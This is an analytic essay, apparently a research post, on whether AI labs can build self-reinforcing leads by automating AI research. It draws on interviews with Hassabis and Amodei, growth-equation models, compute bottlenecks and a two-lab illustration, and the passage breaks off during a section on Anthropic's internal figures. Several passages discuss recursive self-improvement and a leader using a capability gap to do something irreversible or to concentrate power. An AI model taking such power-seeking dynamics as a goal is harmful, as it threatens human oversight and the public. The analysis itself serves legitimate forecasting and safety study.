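He described the delay more specifically to Stebbings. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, might have a complete system for designing drugs in 5 to 10 years. Clinical trials would still take many years, even if a lab did its research a hundred times faster. Regulators would have the data to check the models' predictions only after a few dozen AI-designed drugs had been through the whole process, and they might take another ten years to trust those predictions enough to skip some steps.

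The gradual change Hassabis expects is still large. He described AGI to Stebbings as ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, unfolding over a decade instead of a century, which implies a hundred times the rate of change.

By May 2026, Demis Hassabis had told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He admitted to Axios that he used such "a little bit provocative" terms partly to get governments and economists to prepare. He still expected AGI around 2030, but now thought 2029 was possible. He distinguished the "soft self-improvement" of coding agents from the full self-improvement that all the leading labs were pursuing, and at Davos he had left open whether the full version could work without people. He was also discussing safety measures with the heads of other top labs, which suggests he expected several of them to remain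 near the frontier.

### An advantage from new ideas

Hassabis came closest to claiming a self-reinforcing lead in the Stebbings interview, which 20VC released on 7 April 2026. Stebbings asked whether AI models would become interchangeable or one or two would keep moving ahead of the rest. Hassabis answered that the "three or four leading labs" were "starting to pull away", because tools for coding and mathematics help build the next generation. 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026) advertised the episode as explaining why language models "will not commoditise".

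This describes a self-reinforcing lead, but one shared by a group of labs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all pull further ahead of smaller labs without any of them pulling ahead of the other two. Most of the tools are also on sale, so labs outside the group can use them too.

He then said that labs able to "invent new algorithmic ideas" would have a bigger advantage over the next few years, because it was getting harder to get the same gains from the same ideas. He listed several things that still needed inventing, such as a way for models to keep learning after training, better memory and the ability to plan over long periods.

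This second claim is mostly about people. Hassabis argued that Google had "the deepest and broadest research bench" and that it or DeepMind had made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. Google's researchers made most of those breakthroughs before AI could help much with research. He said he would back the same organisation to make any that were still missing. He was also promoting his own lab, and a competitor would surely dispute his 90% estimate.

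The coding agents that Hassabis called soft self-improvement help most once somebody has an idea to test. If they could already produce the ideas, having many capable human inventors would be less of an advantage. Favaro and Clark report that Claude is much better at running experiments than at choosing them, which suggests that Hassabis is right to value the inventors for now.

This kind of advantage doesn't grow by itself. Hassabis told Stebbings that the open-source community usually takes about six months to work out and re-implement the frontier labs' ideas. If a lab has one major idea every six months and each takes six months to copy, its followers are always one idea behind. If the lab has two ideas in that time, they are two ideas behind, but the delay is still six months. For the delay to grow, copying has to become harder. Google could make it harder by publishing less, as Sutskever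 urged OpenAI to do in 2016, but Hassabis said Google would continue to share research, especially where AI is applied to science.

People can also leave, as Jeff Dean and several other top researchers did four months after the interview. Google caught up despite whatever lead OpenAI had when Google began to reorganise, which shows that an organisation can gain ground by rearranging the people it already has. Hassabis said that DeepMind had returned to the frontier by gathering talent from across the company and pooling its computing power. Google had previously built two or three versions of its largest models. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) dated the acceleration to the past two to three years.

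If AI learns to invent algorithms as well as Google's best researchers do, having those researchers will be much less of an advantage. A lab with weaker researchers and enough chips could then use AI to invent algorithms, and the advantage would pass to whoever had the best AI system for research or the most hardware for experiments. Hassabis's prediction for the next few years therefore applies mainly to the period before AI research is automated.

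## Models from 2025 and 2026 of when a lead would grow

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have described the feedback loop between AI and AI research mostly in words. Since 2025, economists and AI researchers have also modeled it with equations. Most of these models describe a single lab or the whole field, so they address whether progress would speed up but not who would benefit. A few include two or more competitors.

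### The growth equation

The usual starting point is an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of a lab's software, including its algorithms, data and code, and g is the rate at which A grows. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much adding research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A slows the same researchers' progress by about 29%.

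While people do the research, R grows only as fast as a lab can hire. If AI does all of it, better software also means more research, because the same chips can run more automated researchers, or better ones. In the simplest case R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

g = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth then speeds up only if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort.

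If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the last. If λ is 0.4 and β is still 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% more time. If the first doubling takes four months, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) would take 40 months at a steady pace, about 30 months with r at 1.2, and about 56 months with r at 0.8. Progress can therefore be very large for several years even if r is slightly below 1, which rules out an explosion.

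### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson argued that r could be high enough for progress to keep accelerating once AI does all the research. A software intelligence explosion comes from better software alone, without more chips.

Chan, Winter and colleagues reached a similar view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The paper's co-authors include Eth, Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They relied on an earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only one lies entirely above 1.

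Chan and colleagues used averages across the subfields, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months. This assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the research workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas researchers working in parallel usually make each other less productive. Other models are built on the assumption that λ can't exceed 1. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. So a precise estimate of r would show whether progress accelerates but not how quickly, because the speed also depends on the separate values of λ and β.

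The estimates of r could also be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Labs were also adding chips very quickly in those years, so some of the progress that looks like better software may have come from more computing, which would make the estimates too high. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out gains made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

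Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and divides progress into efficiency, which is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both grow fast enough. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that people must still do eventually limit progress, while growth in capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks.

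Tadepalli's central estimates of returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to happen. When all the inputs were varied, an explosion happened in 49% of simulations. It happened in none of the simulations where efficiency improved at rates in the slowest fifth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten.

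Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimated that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, and its staff estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. Even a fourfold gain comes to only about 9% a point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers more than nine times as productive.

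| Estimate | Central value | Range | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| r in three AI subfields (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 3.21 | 1 |
| Efficiency returns (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 1 |
| Capability returns (Tadepalli) | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 1 |
| Productivity gain per index point (Cunningham and colleagues) | 9% | none given | 15% |

The last row describes AI that still needs a lot of human help, while Chan and colleagues estimate what would happen once AI needed none, so the last row doesn't contradict the others. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current figure.

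More detailed models don't necessarily use better data. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added an initial jump in speed when AI takes over research and an upper limit on how good software can get. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs for one key estimate were guesses by five lab employees, and feared that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The same caution applies to any date forecast with these equations.

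### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Automated researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if chips ran short, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting. Or they might choose their experiments so carefully that they needed far fewer experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits progress however much thinking there is.

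Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, the labs used far more of it per employee. From the size of that response, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make a software explosion possible.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest models. These experiments became more expensive over the decade because the models grew, but the labs kept paying for them. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments. Progress could then accelerate only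 if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

Both estimates come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The first falls to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, though they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. They also assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would still hold. If it changed a lot over the decade, both could be wrong, the second badly so.

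Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI could keep speeding them up. That helps if experiments can stay the same size, but not if they have to grow with the largest models. A lab that learns to train ten times as efficiently will use the compute it saves to build a better main model, and testing an idea close to that model's scale will take as many chips as before.

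Labs could get around the bottleneck with small experiments if these reliably predicted the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu show that to keep avoiding it, a lab's AI would have to keep getting better at making those predictions. If a lab could learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the full size, it could run a thousand times as many, but it would get that increase only once. Hassabis's remark that new ideas need testing at a reasonable scale suggests that labs can't yet rely on small experiments alone.

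A compute bottleneck makes an intelligence explosion less likely but makes a lead in chips more valuable, as in the race between the United States and China.

Some training runs also take three months or more. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, points out that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner. If every generation needs a three-month run, a lab can produce at most four a year, however good its researchers are. A follower three months behind would then be one generation behind, and the gap would depend on how much a lab could improve its AI in one generation. Labs can partly avoid the delay by continuing to improve a model after its main training run.

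### Amdahl's law

Work that AI can't speed up causes a similar problem. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when AI speeds up only part of the work:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by how long it used to take, and k is how many times as fast that share becomes. If AI makes 80% of research ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% became instant, the remaining 20% would limit the overall speedup to 5 times.

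The law also limits the advantage of having better AI than a competitor. Suppose the leader's AI makes the same 80% of the work a hundred times as fast, and the follower's makes it ten times as fast. The leader's research becomes about 4.8 times as fast as before, which is only 35% faster than the follower's. If the leader's AI can also do tasks that the follower's can't, so that 99% of the work is a hundred times as fast, the leader's research becomes about 50 times as fast as before, or 14 times as fast as the follower's. The leader therefore gains much more by automating tasks that still need people than by speeding up tasks that both labs have already automated.

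In Tadepalli's model, the maximum speedup from automating research depends heavily on whether tasks can partly replace each other. For example, a lab without enough people to choose the best experiments might run many extra ones instead. If AI can do 90% of the tasks with unlimited computing, but every task is indispensable, research can become at most ten times as fast, which is the limit given by Amdahl's law. If tasks can partly replace each other to the degree that Tadepalli assumes, the limit rises to about 370 times the original speed.

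Bottlenecks can also make a burst of progress look like the start of an explosion. In a simple example from Cunningham and colleagues, a model needs two processes and AI improves only one of them. If the two begin with equal costs, even perfecting one only halves the total cost. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other. During the speedup, the lab that improved the first process soonest would seem to be extending its lead.

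### A model of two labs

Adding a competitor takes one more equation. The two-lab model here is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let x be the natural logarithm of the capability gap, so that x is 0 when the labs are equal and about 0.7 when the leader's system is twice as good. The lead speeds up the leader's growth relative to the follower's by a × x, and spillovers close the gap at a rate of s × x:

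dx/dt = (a − s)x

The lead compounds only if a is larger than s. If a is 0.8 a year and s is 0.5, x doubles in about 2.3 years. Because x is a logarithm, doubling it squares the gap. A leader whose system is twice as good as the follower's would have one 4 times as good after 2.3 years and 16 times as good after 4.6 years. If a is 0.5 and s is 0.8, x halves every 2.3 years, and the leader's system would be only 1.4 times as good after 2.3 years.

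The growth equation suggests that if two otherwise identical labs each use only their own AI for research, a is roughly (λ − β) × g while the gap is small. With the averages that Chan and colleagues used, a starts at about 0.7 per year and grows as progress speeds up. If r is below 1, a is negative, and the gap closes even without spillovers.

Without spillovers, the time lag between two identical labs stays the same however wide the gap becomes, as in the earlier doubling example. Any spillovers shorten the lag. Suppose the follower starts about three months behind, r stays at the level assumed by Chan and colleagues, and s is 0.5 a year. By the time the leader's progress is ten times as fast, the gap has grown from about 1.6 times to more than 5 times, but the lag has fallen to about a month and a half.

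The lag can grow only if the leader has an advantage that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same level of software. The most obvious one is more chips.

### What strengthens a lead

Keeping the best model private raises a, because competitors can't use it in their own research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival firms whose new capabilities become visible and earn money only after a delay. In this model, a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

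More computing power also raises a, because a lab can run more copies of its automated researchers and test more of their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips for running models could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. A competitor with an identical model but a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that this could widen the capability gap between labs even if the ratio of their computing power stayed the same.

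A company that leads in software can gain a lead in chips by spending its AI revenue on more computing. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop, which Altman described, and apply it to single companies as well as to the whole economy. But they note that most of the labs' money still comes from investors rather than customers. If a follower can persuade investors to fund its chips, the company with the best model may not have the largest budget.

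### What weakens it

Spillovers raise s when researchers change jobs, labs copy each other's methods, or customers train their own models on the leader's outputs. Sutskever told Patel that just knowing something is possible can also help. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

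A spillover narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Researchers move both ways between large and small labs, and large labs read what small ones publish, so Epoch AI doubts that copying methods helps labs with little computing power much. It thinks training on a better model's outputs helps them more, and could let them match broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

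A follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own version, while the leader kept making progress. A lab that keeps its best models internal both lowers s and raises a, so secrecy has an unusually large effect in the two-lab model, although the lab then has less revenue to spend on chips.

AI might also speed up copying, because the same automated researchers that help the leader find an idea could help a follower figure out how the leader's product works. If s rose as quickly as a, faster research wouldn't make the gap compound any faster. None of these models includes a good measurement of s or a, so the choice between 0.8 and 0.5 is still a guess.

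### Published models with several competitors

The published model most similar to the two-lab model is in RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), which follows the gaps between two blocs of countries in AI quality, AI adoption, and amount of hardware. A gap in quality can widen on its own, as in an intelligence explosion. Even when the spread of knowledge would otherwise shrink that gap, the other two gaps can make it grow.

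A gap in AI quality and a gap in use can widen each other, because better AI leads to wider use and wider use provides the data and experience to improve the AI. If hardware is plentiful, both gaps grow whenever this feedback is stronger than each gap's tendency to close. Suppose each gap would halve in five years on its own, a rate of 0.14 a year. If each also feeds the other at a rate of 0.3 a year, both eventually grow at about 0.16 a year, doubling roughly every 4.3 years.

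When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use its AI as widely as it wants, which slows the flywheel. But if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware, the follower may be too poor to overcome the shortage. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is "sufficient but not necessary" for lasting economic dominance. If the follower acts early, it can delay or prevent the slower dominance that arises without an explosion, but an explosion is much harder to stop once it has begun.

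These equations describe economies and don't apply neatly to companies. A company can lose its best people to the leader within months, whereas a country that falls behind keeps most of its workers. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that it works reliably. Gaps can grow without limit in the equations, but Sytsma notes that gaps would settle at a very large but finite size if catching up got easier as they widened. In the two-lab illustration, if a is 0.8 and s rises from 0.5 by 0.1 for every unit of x, the gap stops growing when the leader is about 20 times ahead.

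*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing between research, safety and customers, and arriving earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize. Gan assumes the race takes 18 months, a figure taken from a published scenario. In the model, the same progress takes 69 months if all the labs obey a common rule that serves their joint interest.

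Gan mainly asks how fast labs choose to go, but the equations also show how a difference in computing becomes a lead. A lab that uses a quarter of its computing for research finishes in 22.1 months, compared with 18 months for a lab that uses half. The delay is only about four months because chips keep getting more plentiful. But progress is so fast at the end that when the quicker lab finishes, the slower one is less than halfway up Gan's scale of capability. The lead may be decisive if the prize goes to the first lab to finish, but it may matter very little if customers are willing to wait four months.

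Gan also considers what happens if every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. All the labs then work from the same frontier, none can get ahead, and they slow down to the pace of the common rule. This is the extreme case of a very large s. In practice, labs publish later and leave things out, so publication would have a smaller effect.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the start of runaway improvement at the point where AI's contribution to research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. That point depends partly on how labs affect each other's research and how quickly they use results, so a lab could reach it without its AI reaching any particular level of intelligence. The most capable lab might therefore not get there first if a rival used new results much faster.

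### Explosions without lasting leads, and lasting leads without explosions

An intelligence explosion need not give one lab a lasting lead. If several labs have similar chips and automate their research within a few months of each other, they can all go through one, and the followers stay the same number of months behind or catch up. The capability gap may still be enormous for a time. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill could turn into a large difference in capability and power during such a period. Whether the leader could use the gap to do something irreversible depends on what its AI can do in those months and on what others would let the lab do.

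The explosion would also end eventually, because computing and physics limit how good software can get. As the leader neared those limits, its progress would slow, and followers that were still improving quickly would close the gap. The closer today's software is to those limits, the less time a leader would have to turn its lead into a permanent advantage, such as owning most of the world's chips.

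A lead can also last without an explosion. Suppose r is only 0.8, people supply the research effort, and one lab always has ten times as much of it as its rival. Under the growth equation, without spillovers, the larger lab's software eventually becomes about 6.3 times as good as its rival's, and the gap stays there. This lead lasts as long as the larger lab can keep paying for ten times the effort, but it isn't self-reinforcing, because it stops growing.

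Whether a lead grows may depend as much on which inputs AI improves as on how fast it improves them. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, also from Forethought, argues that an explosion in software alone would by default concentrate power in one country or company. If AI also had to improve chips and the factories that make them, many countries and industries would share in the gains. Even a lab that kept its algorithms secret would need other companies to build a chip industry.

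## Early 2026: why no lab had kept a lasting lead

In January 2025 DeepSeek had just startled the industry and Google DeepMind seemed to be trailing OpenAI. A year later Gemini 3 had put Google back near the top of the rankings, and OpenAI had declared a "code red". Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, raised this change in the labs' standing when she interviewed Hassabis and Amodei at Davos in January 2026. The change cast some doubt on the idea that leads in AI reinforce themselves, because the labs were already using AI to write code and the leading lab still kept losing its lead.

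### Closing the loop

Minton Beddoes asked Hassabis how likely it was that models would "close the loop" and improve themselves without people. She called this the crux of the winner-takes-all view of AI. She said the alternative was a more normal technology, in which followers could catch up and compete.

Hassabis said AI definitely wouldn't be a normal technology, but called it "an unknown" whether the self-improvement loop could fully close, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He could see self-improvement working in coding and mathematics, where a system can check its answers quickly. In messier fields, he thought labs might need AGI before they could close the loop. He also counts robotics as part of AGI, and physical hardware may limit how fast a system can improve itself. He said that coming up with the right question or hypothesis was much harder than solving an existing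 problem, and that one or two ingredients might still be missing.

The obstacles Amodei mentioned were chips, chip manufacturing and training time. A lab can plan for these delays, but nobody yet knows how to make Hassabis's missing ingredients. Slow chip production hurts the lab with the fewest chips, while a missing ingredient holds up every lab until one finds it, and that lab might not be the one that was leading.

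Neither Hassabis nor Amodei said whether followers could compete. Hassabis talked about how unusual the technology would be, and Minton Beddoes then asked Amodei about his forthcoming essay instead.

### The podium

A few weeks later, Patel put the question to Amodei more bluntly. If a better AI helps to build the next one, he said, the lab with the best coding model should keep winning. Instead, he saw Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind "shifting around the podium every few months".

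Patel doubted that the tools helped much, citing a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous". He pointed to the new models Anthropic launched every few months and the trouble it took to keep competitors from using its tools. The launches are weak evidence, since more chips and staff would also lead to more launches. The effort to keep competitors out is better evidence that Amodei believes the tools help, but it doesn't show by how much.

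He estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from maybe 5% six months earlier. He said a 5% speed-up "doesn't register", which was why several companies had been at roughly the same point. The speed-up was now becoming one of several factors that mattered, he said, and the leader's advantage was "gradually growing". He added that other companies also make coding models, and that Anthropic was "not perfectly good" at stopping some of them from using its own.

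Amodei compared this to a snowball gathering momentum, with speed-ups of "10%, 20%, 25%, 40%". He also called it a "soft takeoff", with smooth but quite steep exponentials. He said that because of Amdahl's law, Anthropic had to remove everything that still kept the loop from closing, and that this was one of its biggest priorities.

### What 15–20% is worth

A total speed-up applies to all of a lab's progress, not just coding. A lab with a 20% speed-up does in ten months what would otherwise take a year. Suppose its rival still has the old 5% speed-up. In the table, a month of ordinary progress is what a lab would achieve in a month without AI's help.

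| Leader's total speed-up | Ordinary progress gained in a year on a rival at 5% | Time needed to gain two months |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.2 months | 20 months |
| 20% | 1.8 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 2.4 months | 10 months |
| 40% | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 100% | 11.4 months | 2 months |

The timing of releases can easily hide a gain of 1.2 to 1.8 months. If two equally good labs each release a model every four months, with their releases two months apart, each new model beats the other lab's latest and the labs swap places every two months. They would still swap places if one lab were 1.8 months ahead, because its newest model would be two months old by the time the other lab released. The leader stays on top only if its true lead is longer than two months.

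Anthropic hadn't had a full year at a 15–20% speed-up either. If its speed-up had risen steadily from 5% over the previous six months while a rival's stayed at 5%, it would have gained between nine days and two weeks. Patel's podium therefore neither refutes nor supports the snowball, because a two-week advantage and no advantage would produce the same rankings. Amodei was right that everything he was seeing was "consistent with" a snowball, but that barely tests whether there is one.

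Assuming that a rival stays at 5% is also generous to the leader. A lab with a good coding model of its own, or one that quietly used Claude, might get most of the same speed-up. Suppose the leader jumps from 5% to 40% and its rival does the same six months later. The leader gains 2.1 months of ordinary progress before the rival matches its pace, and then its lead stops growing. At the new pace, the rival needs a month and a half to make that much progress. The two-lab condition still applies, so the leader would keep pulling away only if it kept finding new speed-ups faster than its rivals got hold of the old ones.

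### Amodei's later estimates

In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, Amodei also estimated that AI had increased total factor productivity by 20–30%, up from 10–15% a year earlier. The interview came out in June, but a photo caption in Egypt Independent dates it to 30 April, so the 10–15% figure describes the spring of 2025.

| Period described | Speed-up from AI | Interview |
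|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 10–15% | Chang |
| About August 2025 | maybe 5% | Patel |
| February 2026 | 15–20% | Patel |
| Late April 2026 | 20–30% | Chang |

The two interviews are hard to reconcile. AI's contribution surely didn't halve between the spring and summer of 2025, so at least one of the earlier figures must be wrong. These are a chief executive's off-the-cuff guesses, and he told Patel he was unsure ("maybe, I don't know").

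The difference matters a lot for the snowball because it changes how long a rival would have to respond. In the Chang interview, the speed-up doubles in a year. If it kept doing so, it would reach about 50% in spring 2027 and 100% in spring 2028, which would give a rival years. In the Patel interview, the speed-up more than triples in six months. At that rate, it would reach about 60% by August 2026 and pass 200% by February 2027, which would give a rival only months. The 20–30% figure from late April doesn't show which path is right, because both pass through that range at about that time.

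In economics, total factor productivity is how much output a given amount of all inputs produces. For a lab, those inputs include chips as well as staff. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the interview, specifies that Amodei meant the productivity of research and development. It also reports his view that self-improvement is continuous, with no moment when it suddenly runs out of control.

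This is a much stricter measure than the amount of code. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Both figures could be right if writing code used to take up about 23% of the time needed to make a better model, because by Amdahl's law, making that part eight times as fast would speed up the whole by 25%. Some of the extra code may also be less useful than the old code, in which case the share could be larger.

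In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. This shouldn't be compared with Amodei's figure as a 100% speed-up, because the increase could come from buying more chips and hiring more people, which his measure is meant to leave out.

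Chang also asked whether a long-term lead was possible when a developer could switch from Claude to ChatGPT or Gemini in an afternoon, and how long a serious competitor would need to replicate what Anthropic had built. Amodei said Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality" and had never counted on customers being slow to switch. He didn't say how long a competitor would need.

If Anthropic was very far ahead by then, Amodei's estimates suggest that AI doing research was not the main reason. Even if AI sped up Anthropic's work by 30% and a rival's by 5%, the three months since February would have added only about three weeks to Anthropic's lead. When Chang asked how Anthropic shipped products so quickly, Amodei ranked Claude second, behind the company's unity and shared culture. Culture may well be a lasting advantage, but a better model doesn't obviously improve it. Amodei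 told Chang that he spent probably half his time talking to the company about culture, because the dilution that came with fast hiring was a constant risk to it.

### Three or four firms, like cloud computing

Amodei told Patel that he didn't expect AI to become a monopoly (a word, he said, that his lawyers never want him to use). He expected three or perhaps four firms, as in cloud computing, where a few companies rent out most of the world's servers. His argument has three parts:

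- Monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, where each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. He doesn't think AI works this way.
- Entry is very expensive. Someone with $100 billion to spend would also have to bet on acquiring skills that the existing firms already have, and a new competitor would drive down the profits it was hoping to share.
- Models differ from each other more than cloud services do. Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different kinds of coding, so customers have reasons to use more than one.

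He compared the result to a Cournot equilibrium, a standard economic model in which a few firms each choose how much to sell, given what the others are selling. In the simplest version, with identical firms, three firms charge half the markup over cost that a monopolist would, and four charge 40% of it, so profits are lower than a monopolist's but don't disappear.

In that version the firms stay identical, but the snowball effect is a reason to think they won't. Amodei treats network effects as the ordinary route to monopoly. But a lab whose model speeds up work on its next model also has a self-reinforcing advantage, even if its users gain nothing from each other. Amodei described this advantage earlier in the interview but left it out of his argument about market structure.

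Amodei also described two things that could slow the snowball. First, returns to research spending diminish. In his example, a lab that raises the share of its computing devoted to research from half to 70% has 1.4 times as much for research, but gets only a slightly better model. Second, labs have to order data centres a year or two before they know what they will earn. If he bought $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came in at $800 billion, he said, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. Patel objected that the extra computing would matter if a competitor bought it. Amodei conceded "some gain", but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first. A leading lab that believes this can't simply use its lead to buy as many chips as it would like.

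### How big a snowball the market could survive

The Cournot model also shows roughly how far a follower could fall behind and stay in business. With two firms, the follower keeps selling as long as its costs are below the price the leader would charge as a monopolist. Suppose the most any customer would pay is ten times the leader's cost. As a monopolist, the leader would charge 5.5 times its cost, so the follower can survive until its costs reach that level. If better methods cut costs fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, a 5.5-fold cost gap equals about 15 months of ordinary progress.

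A leader with a 15–20% speed-up, facing a rival at 5%, would need eight to twelve years to open a gap of that size. If the leader's research ran five times as fast as it would without AI, and the rival's speed-up was still 5%, it would need less than four months. So a lead could easily snowball while the group of firms stayed stable at the speeds Amodei described in February, but hardly at the speeds he expected later, unless the rivals sped up too. The example treats quality and cost as interchangeable and assumes that customers see the products as the same. Real differences between models would let a follower last longer, though probably not if the leader's model became much better at everything.

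The leading labs could also stay close together if they all sped up together, much as Hassabis described in April. That would require the tools that speed them up to keep leaking, or each lab to build its own. Leaks are expensive to stop. Amodei told Chang that cutting off access to Anthropic's models in China had cost the company several hundred million dollars, then a significant fraction of its revenue, and that withholding Mythos had hurt it commercially.

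Amodei apparently expects the group to last well beyond today's coding tools. In the equilibrium he described to Patel, the "country of geniuses in a data center" already exists and spending on training has levelled off. That is hard to reconcile with his January essay, in which he said the first country to close the loop might gain a runaway advantage. Countries differ more in their access to chips than American labs do, which might explain the difference, but he didn't make that argument.

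Amodei mentioned one exception. He said that if AI models can produce new AI models by themselves, that ability could spread through the whole economy until "anyone can build anything" and no company has any lasting protection from competition. He placed this long after the country of geniuses and wasn't sure what would happen then. The self-reinforcing argument implies that one lab would be too far ahead to catch at this stage, which is nearly the opposite of Amodei's guess about companies.

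Patel thought AI might already be heading that way. He argued that AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intelligence, which AGI would make abundant, and that few technologies spread as fast as new AI methods. Amodei answered that some parts of AI research were not moving as fast as coding. He expected the whole economy to move at about the same pace once models were building the next models. He worried more about geography, and imagined growth of 50% a year in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, with little change elsewhere.

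His exception probably goes too far. He had given two reasons why entry is hard, capital and expertise, and an AI that builds AI removes only the need for expertise. A newcomer would still need chips, and the established labs would already have placed most of their orders.

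## June to September 2026: what Anthropic and OpenAI measured inside

Amodei's estimates of how much AI had sped up Anthropic were guesses he made in interviews. In June 2026 Anthropic published measurements of its own work, and OpenAI did the same in September. The figures show AI agents doing a large and growing share of the work in AI research, but neither company used them to estimate an overall speed-up. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published such an estimate for Anthropic in November, after spending eleven weeks inside the company.

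### Anthropic's figures

In *When AI builds itself*, the June account by Favaro and Clark, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure includes only production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, which also include scripts and experimental code.

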